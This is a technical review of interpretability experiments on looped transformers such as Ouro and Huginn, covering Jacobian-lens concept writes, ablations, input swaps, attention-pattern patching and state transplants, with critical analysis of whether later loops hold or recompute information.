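Layer 30 of Ouro runs four times, so "layer 30" doesn't identify a single step. An ordinary recording tool keeps only the last of the four results. Wang and Reid therefore unrolled the loop into numbered virtual layers, one for each execution. With layers and loops counted from zero, layer $\ell$ of loop $k$ in Ouro becomes virtual layer $48k+\ell$, so layer 30 is virtual layer 78 in the second loop and 174 in the fourth. Layer $i$ of pass $k$ in Huginn's core becomes virtual layer $2+4k+i$. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*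 (2025) had already unrolled Huginn the same way to read its states. Ouro has 192 virtual layers and Huginn has 68, and a gate can cover any of them.

Huginn also needs a fixed random seed. Otherwise, two runs on the same prompt would start from different noise and differ before anyone intervened.

To decide what to write or remove at each address, Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 for standard transformers. The lens measures how a small change in the state $h_v$ at layer $v$ affects the state at a later target layer, averaged over many texts (here 1,000 passages of 128 tokens):

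$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{target}}}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad d = \frac{J_v^{\top}u}{\lVert J_v^{\top}u\rVert}.$$

Here $u$ is the vector the output layer uses to score a word. A small change $\delta$ at layer $v$ changes that word's score at the target by about $u\cdot J_v\delta = (J_v^{\top}u)\cdot\delta$, so a push of a given size raises the score most when it is in the direction $d$. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts this approach with earlier lenses, which mainly estimate the next word and are of little use for interventions.

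The average becomes uninformative over long distances because a push has different effects on different prompts, and these differences cancel out. Wang and Reid therefore fitted a separate lens for each loop of Ouro. In Huginn, each lens worked only for the one or two passes before its target, so they fitted several lenses and intervened in the windows of the last three.

### Writing a concept into Ouro

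In the main experiment, the answer to each prompt depended on an intermediate concept. For example, to name the capital of "the country where the Eiffel Tower stands", the model needs the concept France. The experimenters took the state's component along the direction for that concept and moved it to the direction for another concept. They did this at every token position, in the middle layers of chosen loops. If the new concept were Japan, the trial would succeed only if the model answered "Tokyo".

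The change worked in 42% of the 192 trials in Qwen and 38% in Ouro when it covered Ouro's loops 2, 3 and 4. Changing only loop 2 worked in 21% of trials, only loop 3 in 29% and only loop 4 in 25%. The table gives the number of successes by category where Wang and Reid report it. No trials succeeded in a fourth category, numbers.

| Loops changed | All (of 192) | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) |
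|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 40 | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 only | 48 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 2, 3 and 4, at double strength | 14 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

To see why changing a single loop failed, they tracked the ranks of both answers at the end of each loop. In failed trials that changed loop 2 alone, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 after loop 2 but fell to 44 by loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops had undone the change, much as later layers do in self-repair. No loop follows loop 4 to undo a change there, but that change came too late to displace the original answer, which was already in first place when the loop began. The change raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11.

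The 29% result for loop 3 is higher than the result for either of the other single loops, although Wang and Reid say that loop 3 falls between these extremes, as their account requires. Two opposite kinds of failure could produce a peak in the middle, but the 95% intervals of the three results overlap, so there may be no peak.

Wang and Reid conclude that a write has to cover all remaining loops. That doesn't hold for countries, where changing loop 2 alone worked in 31 trials and changing all three loops worked in 33. Months and animals account for 31 of the longer gate's 33 additional successes. For countries, then, the effect of changing loop 2 lasted through two further loops, as expected if the model holds the concept or something derived from it. Wang and Reid also note that the directions for different countries are further apart than those for different months. Some of the failures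 may therefore have more to do with how cleanly a write separates two concepts than with how long the state can hold one.

The longer gate also intervenes three times as often. Doubling the strength across all three loops reduced success to 7%, so a stronger intervention isn't always better. But a stronger write in one loop might still have exceeded 21%.

### Removing one direction or ten

Ablation initially seemed to give clear evidence of recomputation. Wang and Reid took 42 prompts that Ouro answered correctly and removed, only in loop 2, the direction for the concept that the answer depends on. All 42 answers stayed correct. They then widened the ablation. At every layer and token position they intervened on, they removed the ten word directions that best reconstructed the state there in an undisturbed run, and only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct. The table shows how many answers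 stayed correct after each ablation in both looped models. "Early" means loop 2 in Ouro and the second-to-last window in Huginn, and the control removes the directions of unrelated or random words.

| Where the directions were removed | Ouro, one direction | Ouro, ten directions | Huginn, one direction | Huginn, ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chosen loops or windows | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
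| Early only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Last only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Control, all | 42 of 42 | 37 of 42 | 28 of 28 | 26 of 28 |

Ouro's later loops have no access to the original prompt, so whatever they use to restore a concept must have passed through loop 2 in the state of some token. Wang and Reid write that later loops derive the content again from the raw context, which is accurate only if "context" means these states. Removing one direction in loop 2 leaves enough information in the states to restore the answer, but the wider ablation, which removes ten, usually doesn't. That ablation should have done little harm if the later loops could work out the answer again from the prompt.

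The 42 out of 42 result may not involve any restoration either. The state could contain the concept in several directions, so removing one would leave usable copies. Alternatively, the answer itself could have survived. In undisturbed runs, it already had a median rank between 1 and 3 at the end of loop 1, so an intervention on the intermediate concept in loop 2 may come after the model has used that concept, in which case the later loops would only be holding the answer. Repeating the ablation in loop 1, before there is an answer to hold, would help to separate these cases.

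Removing ten random directions is a weaker control for the wider ablation than it seems. The ten ablated directions were chosen because they describe the state well, so they must account for more of it than random ones, and removing them changes the state more. Some of the damage may come from the size of that change, regardless of what the directions represent.

The table also contradicts the claim that ablations in Ouro must cover every remaining loop. Removing one direction in the last loop alone left 32 correct answers, compared with 30 when the ablation covered all three loops. Removing ten directions left no correct answers in either case, and removing them in loop 2 alone was nearly as effective.

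### Rebuilding or translating

Wang and Reid's second argument that Ouro rebuilds its contents uses the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". "Italy" is readable in the middle layers of loops 2 and 3. But when they used the average Jacobian to carry the state from one to the other, "Italy" was lost, although it survived being carried a similar distance within Qwen. They infer that the loop boundary destroys the concept and that the next loop derives it again.

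Their explanation of the mechanism allows a milder reading, in which the model may translate "Italy" between loops rather than recompute it. Training forces the state at the end of each loop into a form from which the output layer can read a word, and the next loop turns it back into its own internal form. "Italy" could pass between loops in the form the output layer reads, and an averaged linear map could easily miss it. The agreement LSTM in an earlier section likewise held grammatical number in one form at the subject and another afterwards. A more direct test would be to remove everything about Italy from the state at the loop's end and check whether loop 3 still arrives at "Italy".

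A looped transformer can carry forward a change made in a single pass. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that runs a four-layer block six times to follow chains of facts stored in its weights. In ten-step chains, they replaced only the part of the state that identifies the current entity, at one token in one pass, with the same part from another chain. When they did this at one of passes 2 to 5, the final answer followed the other chain in 79 to 97% of cases, at least 67 percentage points more than after equally large changes in random directions. When the other chain had reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases.

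These later passes continued from the new entity instead of restoring the old one. This may be partly because the model had rarely reached an answer by then, whereas Ouro usually had one before loop 2 began. The replacements also came from real runs of a model trained only on this task, so they probably fitted its states better than a direction averaged over Wikipedia text fits Ouro's.

### Huginn's last window

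In Huginn, the same write succeeded in only 25 of 192 trials. Huginn is also weaker at the task, answering 28 of 64 unmodified prompts correctly, compared with 42 for Ouro. Changing the last window alone gave the same 25 successes as changing all three, with identical numbers in each category, while changing only the second-to-last window gave 5. Ablation followed the same pattern (see the table above). An intervention a few passes before the end of the loop has almost no effect on the output.

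For a prompt about the capital of "the country famous for sushi", the lens decoded "Tokyo" from Huginn's state by the second or third pass and continued to do so up to the sixteenth. The interventions make it unlikely that the state simply keeps "Tokyo" throughout, since a changed state should then stay changed. The lens readings alone would have suggested that Huginn holds information for many passes.

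The wider ablation is the best evidence that Huginn can rebuild information after it is removed. Removing ten directions in the second-to-last window left 27 of 28 answers correct, whereas removing ten in Ouro's loop 2 left 6 of 42. Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at the next pass and Ouro doesn't, which would explain the difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the two gates cover different amounts of computation and the ten directions account for less of Huginn's state than of Ouro's. A network that can rebuild a concept may also still hold it, rather than recompute it, in an ordinary run.

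### Weakening and swapping the input

Wang and Reid then left Huginn's state alone and intervened on the input $e$ that the model receives at each pass. If the state held the answer, changing the input late in the loop shouldn't matter. They first multiplied $e$ by $\alpha$ from a chosen pass onward. At $\alpha = 0.75$, seven or eight of the eight test prompts kept their original next token. At 0.25 or below, none did, even when only the last four of the sixteen passes received the weakened input. When they removed the input from pass 8 onward, the median rank of the expected answer went from 11 just before the removal to 2,749 one pass later, and then to about 40,000, which is chance level.

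Wang and Reid also swapped the input for that of another prompt, using three pairs of prompts that differed in one word. They tried both directions and several starting points, and the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, including when the swap began at pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one came close to first place within about four. They conclude that Huginn continuously recomputes its contents from the input, with a memory of about two passes, and that its state is "not a memory buffer".

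### Would a memory have passed these tests?

Weakening the input may damage Huginn in the same way that an empty input can damage a network that holds its digit. Every training run began with a meaningless state and an intact input. Because no run combined a useful state with a missing input, the core's layers could fail on that combination even if the state still contained the answer.

The two experiments together suggest that this happened. After the complete cut, the answer became almost unreadable within one pass. After a swap, the old answer took about two passes to fade, even though the new input was working against it. If the state can keep an answer for two passes despite a conflicting input, losing it after one pass with no input probably reflects damage, at least in part. The lens may also have failed, since Wang and Reid fitted it on runs with a normal input. But a failed lens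 can't explain the wrong outputs, which they observed directly.

Swaps keep the input normal, but they can't tell a missing memory from one that the new input overwrites. A memory that keeps the latest signal until another arrives would also give the new prompt's answer every time. Consider a state that moves halfway towards the input $y$ at each pass:

$$s_{k+1} = \tfrac12 s_k + \tfrac12 y.$$

With $y = 8$, the state settles at 8. If $y$ changes to 0, the state goes to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, so after four passes it is close to the new input's value. If $y$ instead falls to a quarter of its value, the state moves towards 2. This system would fail both of Wang and Reid's tests for a memory buffer, yet it carries half of its content from each pass to the next. Some looped designs explicitly include such a carry-over. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes one that multiplies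 each entry of the state by a learned factor between 0 and 1 before adding the input.

Geiping and colleagues compared Huginn's loop to gradient descent, which improves a solution step by step. Gradient descent needs the data at every step, but the current solution holds its progress so far, so it doesn't recompute the solution from scratch each time. Huginn could work similarly, using the input to correct a result that the state carries.

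The outcome of the swaps also follows fairly directly from Huginn's intended behaviour. Its designers wanted path independence, which *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) describes as convergence to the same limiting behaviour from any starting state. Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn follows similar trajectories from different random starts. For a path-independent model, the state left by twelve passes on the old prompt is just another starting state, so the new input should eventually determine the answer. This makes the result in all 30 configurations easier to believe. The main new information is therefore that the old answer fades in about two passes.

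A fairer test would swap in a normal input that doesn't favour any answer. For example, the experimenter could replace the sushi prompt's input with that of an equally long prompt that doesn't identify a country. If "Tokyo" survived for many passes, the state would be holding it. If it faded within two passes, the case for recomputation would be much stronger. So far, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that Huginn's output depends on the input even in the last four passes, and that an old answer doesn't last long in its state when the input favours a different one.

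### Architecture or training

Wang and Reid warn against attributing the contrast between the models to input injection. They tested one pretrained model of each design, and the two also differ in whether training covered every loop, in training recipe and in loop size. A version of Ouro with further training in reasoning gave similar results, with 35% success for writes in all three loops and 17% for writes in loop 2 alone. However, it started from the same pretrained weights, so it isn't an independent test of the design.

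Training alone can change when information becomes available. Massoli and colleagues trained looped models on invented biographies in eight configurations. Each configuration had two versions, one trained only on the output of the last loop and the other trained on the output of every loop, with a separate final normalisation for each loop. When they read the states with a trained lens, the first version needed between 2.0 and 6.8 loops to reach 95% of its final score, while the second reached it after one. The stored facts were equally readable in both versions at the end. The comparison changes the supervision and the normalisation together, and it measures when a fact is readable, not whether later loops hold it. It still shows that a difference in timing between Ouro and Huginn needn't come from their architecture.

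Wang and Reid call for matched models with and without injection. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have now trained such pairs, in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, using models with 730 million parameters that differed only in injection. In a design like Huginn's, with a looped middle section, injection raised the score on a set of varied reasoning tasks from 48.3 to 54.9 but lowered it on school mathematics problems from 62.0 to 59.5. The model without injection must have kept what it needed of each problem in its states through eight passes, so looping by itself doesn't prevent a transformer from holding information.

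Other training runs gave conflicting results on whether injection is necessary. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), the version without injection failed to train, while in *Closing the Loop* (2026), four versions with injection all had a higher training loss than the version without it, about 1.90 compared with 1.78. These comparisons measure performance and don't track information from pass to pass. Applying the writes and ablations to a pair of models like Huang and colleagues', one with injection and one without, would show whether injection makes a model rely less on its state. The input swap can test only the model with injection, because the other has no repeated input to replace.

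## Looped transformers: what each loop contributes

A looped transformer uses the same weights in every loop, but the state that enters the block changes from one loop to the next. The block may therefore repeat one operation or do different work each time. To find out which, an experimenter has to change the input to one particular loop or the computation inside it, because observing the states isn't enough.

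### Layers that settle into a cycle

Blayney and colleagues ran four looped language models on 256 school mathematics problems for up to 128 loops. In three of them (Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to looping), the state after each layer soon stopped changing from loop to loop. Different layers settled on different states, so the model went through the same cycle in every loop. The states of the fourth model, Ouro 1.4B, kept drifting.

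Layers can still be transforming their input after a looped block settles into a steady cycle. Suppose that a block has two layers, one that halves the state and one that adds 3. From any starting number, repeated loops bring the state close to 3 after the first layer and 6 after the second. A block whose layers ignore their input and always write 3 and 6 settles into the same cycle, so an observer who sees only those states can't tell which block is which. If an experimenter replaces the 6 with 10 at the end of one loop, the first block produces 5 and 8 in the next loop, while the second produces 3 and 6 again.

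Attention also settles when the state does, because a layer's attention pattern can change between loops by at most a constant times the change in its input. In Ouro, each layer's attention patterns stayed similar over the first eight loops even though the states drifted. But Blayney and colleagues averaged this comparison over all heads, and a few heads could change their patterns without affecting the average much. Each loop of Ouro also looked rather like a full run through an ordinary transformer, with the next word becoming more readable from the state towards the end of the loop. In later loops, the early layers made the next word less readable, which fits the suggestion that Ouro translates its state at every loop boundary.

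### Uneven progress on a graph walk

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small looped transformers on a task in which progress is easy to count. Each prompt lists ten arrows between ten nodes, with one arrow leaving and one entering each node. It then names a starting node, and the model must predict the node reached after following eight arrows. Some models ran a two-layer block eight times and others six. The training loss covered only the answer after the last loop, so it did not specify how to divide the walk among the loops.

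To follow the walk, the researchers used the output layer to turn the state after each loop into a predicted node. In five of the twelve eight-loop models, the most common prediction moved one node per loop. In two others, it moved two nodes per loop for four loops and then stayed at the answer. In one six-loop model, it moved two nodes in each of the second and third loops and one node in each of the last three.

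These predictions are an imperfect record of what the block does. In one model, the most common prediction jumped seven nodes in a single loop. A two-layer block is unlikely to have followed seven arrows one after another in that loop. The model had probably made progress earlier in a form that the output layer couldn't decode, perhaps by joining arrows into longer jumps at other positions.

### Choosing the next move of a frozen loop

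Wu and colleagues then tested whether the incoming state determines what a loop does. They let a six-loop model finish its walk and ran one more loop with the weights frozen. Before that loop, they changed the state of every token with a learned linear map $J$:

$$h_7 = F(J(h_6)), \qquad J(h) = h(D + AB) + b.$$

Here $F$ is the block, $D$ is a diagonal matrix, $AB$ is a matrix of rank 48 and $b$ is a vector. One version of $J$, the one-hop map, was trained to make the seventh loop output the node one arrow beyond the answer. Another, the two-hop map, was trained to make it output the node two arrows beyond. On new graphs, the extra loop moved one node in 48.2% of cases without a map and in 99.6% with the one-hop map. With the two-hop map, it output the node two arrows beyond in 98.2% of cases.

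The map handles each token separately, so only the frozen block can look up an arrow listed elsewhere in the prompt. Wu and colleagues separated the two contributions more directly in a looped version of Qwen3-8B, which they had trained to carry out one to four updates in tasks such as repeated doubling. They fitted a map on requests for up to eight updates. In the test, the map was on for the first four loops of every run, and the runs differed only after that. The table gives the accuracy on requests for five to eight updates.

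| After the fourth loop | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Four more loops with the map | 89.7% |
| Four more loops without the map | 28.6% |
| The map four times, without the block | 31.3% |
| Nothing more | 25.6% |

Neither the map nor the block achieves much alone in these later loops, so the map may either select an operation the block already has or help create a new one. To investigate, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-loop graph models from identical starting weights. One model in each pair learned only from the final answer, while the other also learned to advance one node per loop. With a fitted map, the models trained step by step moved one node in 100% of cases and two nodes in 13.2%, while those trained only on the final answer moved one node in 66.5% and two nodes in 50.5%.

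Wu and colleagues conclude that the map selects among computations the block has already learned. Their tests of two maps in a row are consistent with this. In three six-loop models whose own predictions had advanced two nodes at a time, applying the two-hop map twice gave the right node in 85 to 98% of cases, but applying the one-hop map twice did so in only 18 to 23%. In the model that had advanced both one and two nodes at a time, the two-hop map gave the right node in 68% of cases and the one-hop map in 94%. A map seems to work best when it produces a move that the model already makes by itself.

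A similar comparison in Ouro is less convincing. The model had to name the pair of opposites that a rule deletes from a list of words at a given step, and the researchers fitted the maps on requests for steps 1 to 8. At steps 5 to 8, the model trained only on final answers reached 98.0% with a map, and the one trained on every step reached 7.8%. But in the step-by-step training, the requested number of deletions was always four, so that model never had to use the number in the prompt and may have failed for this reason, even if its loops could carry out the deletions.

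Control over the loops also weakens with repetition. When the researchers applied the one-hop map before every extra loop, accuracy fell from 99.6% in the first extra loop to 57.9% in the third and 9.7% in the eighth, which is about chance for ten nodes. They had trained the map for a single extra loop, and applying it repeatedly presumably moves the state away from the states it was trained on.

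### Separating where a head reads from what it reads

An attention head's output is $z = \alpha V$, where the pattern $\alpha$ contains the share of attention given to each token and the values $V$ contain what the head can read from each token. Copying the whole output from one run into another transfers both. Wu and colleagues also copied the pattern alone, so that it was applied to the recipient run's own values.

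Suppose the donor run has reached node C in a graph where C leads to D, so it answers D. The recipient run has reached A in a different graph, where A leads to B and C leads to E, so it answers B. Patching in only the donor's attention pattern should make the recipient's head read the arrow that leaves C in its own graph, which changes the answer to E. If the head's whole output is patched in instead, the answer should become D. Neither run would answer E by itself, so that answer is a good sign that the patch has changed only where the head reads.

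| Copied from donor to recipient | Head's output | Predicted answer | Success in graph models | Success in Ouro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | $\alpha_{\text{donor}}V_{\text{recipient}}$ | E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Whole output | $\alpha_{\text{donor}}V_{\text{donor}}$ | D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

The graph results come from one head in the seventh loop. They are averages over three models, which the researchers picked because the models' predictions had advanced at both speeds. They include only pairs in which both runs were right beforehand. The Ouro results cover all 256 pairs. Each Ouro prompt contained ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" and a question about who had the letter after eight transfers. Wu and colleagues had trained Ouro-2.6B on one to four transfers. They had also fitted a map, which acts before loops 2, 3 and 4, using one to eight transfers. They patched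 sixteen heads in loop 4.

In Ouro, the patterns could also substitute for the map. Ouro answered 251 of another 256 eight-transfer questions correctly with the map and none without it. Inserting the sixteen heads' patterns from the run with the map into the run without it produced 248 correct answers. Inserting only the values produced no correct answers, and neither did inserting patterns from loop 2, from an unrelated prompt or from other heads in the same layers.

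The failure of the loop-2 patterns shows that these heads need to read from different places in different loops, but not that the two loops perform different operations. If every loop followed a few more transfers by the same rule, a pattern from loop 2 would still point to the wrong sentence in loop 4. The result also suggests that average similarity can hide important differences. Ouro's attention may look much the same from loop to loop, as it did in the smaller version that Blayney and colleagues studied, while differences in a few heads determine the answer.

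The sixteen heads are in three of the last seven layers of the final loop. By then, the run with the map has probably worked out most of the chain, and its attention pattern points to the sentence that contains the answer. With that pattern patched in, a run that has not worked out the chain can read the right name from that sentence. The experiment explains how Ouro retrieves the last name, but not what the first three loops contribute. Patching the patterns in the first three loops and checking whether loop 4 then attends to the right sentence would be more informative about their contribution.

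Wu and colleagues tested the choice of operation more directly in the graph models. They ran the model twice from the same prompt and state $h_6$, once with the one-hop map and once with the two-hop map, then exchanged the second layer's attention patterns between the runs. Two-hop patterns raised the share of two-hop answers in the one-hop run from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the reverse exchange raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. So the length of the move depends largely, but not entirely, on where the second layer attends. They also exchanged patterns between runs with and without the one-hop map, at the answer position only. Patterns from the run with the map raised accuracy in the run without it from 39.2% to 61.6%, far below the 99.7% achieved with the map.

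### The same facts in every loop

For the graph models, the arrows are in the prompt, where any loop can read them. Facts stored in the weights are harder to access in an ordinary transformer, because the layers that carry out the second hop may never have learned the fact required for it.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested whether looping removes the obstacle. They used 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities and built the two-hop training questions from only 95% of the facts. The models ran a four-layer block one, two, four or eight times. On questions built from the other 5%, models that ran the block once failed completely. Models with two loops had some success after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and models with four loops reached it after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation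 as two loops of four layers, never succeeded. Kohli and colleagues note that Boshi Wang and co-workers had found the same failure in ordinary transformers in 2024.

Kohli and colleagues also used the output layer to read the states of the two-loop model and the eight-layer one. In both, the entity that links the two facts became readable at the first relation, even for facts that the model had never combined in training. Only the looped model then produced the right answer at the second relation. Its second loop uses the same weights as its first, so in principle the second loop can look up any fact that the first can. Back-patching is meant to give an ordinary transformer a similar second chance to look up a fact.

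Shared weights alone didn't produce this ability. The looped models first memorised the training questions, and at that stage the linking entity wasn't reliably readable. Much later, they began to answer new questions built from the practised facts, and they answered questions built from the unpractised facts only after mastering those. The four-loop model took about 100 passes through the training data to memorise the questions and roughly 10,000 to reach the last stage. Every loop used the same block throughout training, so looping lets a model reuse an operation, but the model still has to learn to do so. Presumably the first loop has to leave the linking entity in a form that the early layers can use when the block runs again.

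### Transplants beyond the training length

A model that has learned an operation it can repeat should be able to solve longer problems than those in its training data. Kohli and colleagues found that a model trained with eight loops on chains of up to 12 facts could follow chains of 19 when it ran more loops. Liang and colleagues used transplants to find out what happens inside such models. They trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens (a starting entity and 11 relations) and tested mainly on inputs of 15 tokens, which require 14 hops.

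Their model with input injection applies one relation per loop to the entity at the answer position, so in this model each loop corresponds to one step of the task. In their model without injection, which follows Kohli and colleagues' design, the entity reached after $k$ relations becomes readable at the position of relation $k$. Each loop makes these entities readable at one or two more positions.

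To test whether this second model uses these entities, Liang and colleagues paired each of 64 chains with a donor chain that had the same relations but a different starting entity. In every loop from the third to the last, they replaced the recipient's state at position 5 with the donor's state from the same loop. If the model continues from the transplanted entity, every later entity should match the donor's chain. The donor's entity was the top prediction at position 6 in 90.6% of cases and at position 14 in 71.9%, and the final answer matched the donor's in 73.4%.

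They also intervened beyond the trained range, at position 12 from the eighth loop onwards. The donor's next entity became the top prediction at position 13 in 56.25% of cases, with an average probability of 0.320. When they moved the same donor state to position 11, that entity's probability at position 13 was only 0.059. This would be expected if the model applied relation 12 to the misplaced entity. Moving the state to position 14 changed nothing at position 13, but this control couldn't have shown an effect because position 13 can't attend to later positions.

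Another control used a donor that had reached the same entity at position 12 by a different route. The right entity's probability at position 13 should have stayed at 0.745, but it fell to 0.344. It fell to 0.038 with the donor that carried a different entity. General disruption may therefore account for more than half of that larger drop, although it can't explain why the donor's own entity became more likely. These transplants also stayed in place until the last loop, so they don't show in which loop the model used the state.

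### Readable but no longer usable

Liang and colleagues narrowed the intervention to a single loop. While the front was at position 12, they inserted the state that represents the second entity in a chain there. The model should then apply relation 13 to that entity. The expected result had an average probability of 0.336 at position 13, compared with 0.037 for the entity that had followed in the original chain. The loop had evidently applied the relation at the new position, two hops beyond the longest chain in training. With the same transplant at position 16, however, the expected result's probability was only 0.057.

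The effect of a donor state depended strongly on its age. Liang and colleagues compared a "fresh" state, taken when the entity first became readable, with an "aged" one from the same position five loops later. The output layer could still identify the entity from the aged state in 96.9% of cases. But in a test within the trained range, the expected next entity reached a probability of only 0.038 with the aged state, compared with 0.650 with the fresh one. Adding the average difference between fresh and aged states, rescaled to a typical length, restored the probability to 0.698. A probe or an output-layer reading would miss this change because the entity is still readable, even though the next step can hardly use it.

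The position that receives the entity must also be in the right state. Resetting the next relation's position to its state from before the first loop lowered the probability from 0.650 to 0.057, although the relation was still perfectly readable there. So a loop can fail to perform its usual operation even when it has the right weights, entity and relation.

More loops therefore don't always help. Kohli and colleagues found that, for both short and long chains, the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grew for a number of loops and then shrank. Blayney and colleagues prevented a related problem in small language models by multiplying the state carried between loops by 0.25. These models stayed stable far beyond the 16 loops used in training, while models with a factor of 1 deteriorated. But stability may not be enough for a long chain, because the state has to keep changing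 until the last relation. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling into a fixed cycle helps or restricts reasoning.

In the model that receives its input at every loop, a late failure can depend heavily on the incoming state. Liang and colleagues gave this model pairs of prompts with the same first 19 relations, one of which continued for ten more. Between hops 12 and 19, the model found the right entity in 84.0% of cases on the shorter prompt but only 5.5% on the longer one. The shared relations had identical states in both runs because their tokens can't attend to anything later, but the answer position comes last and can attend to the extra relations. For each hop, they copied only the answer position's state from the short run into the long run, just before the loop that performs that hop. Accuracy on the longer prompt rose to 83.6%, so the block could still carry out the step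 in these loops, but the longer prompt had spoiled the state it received.
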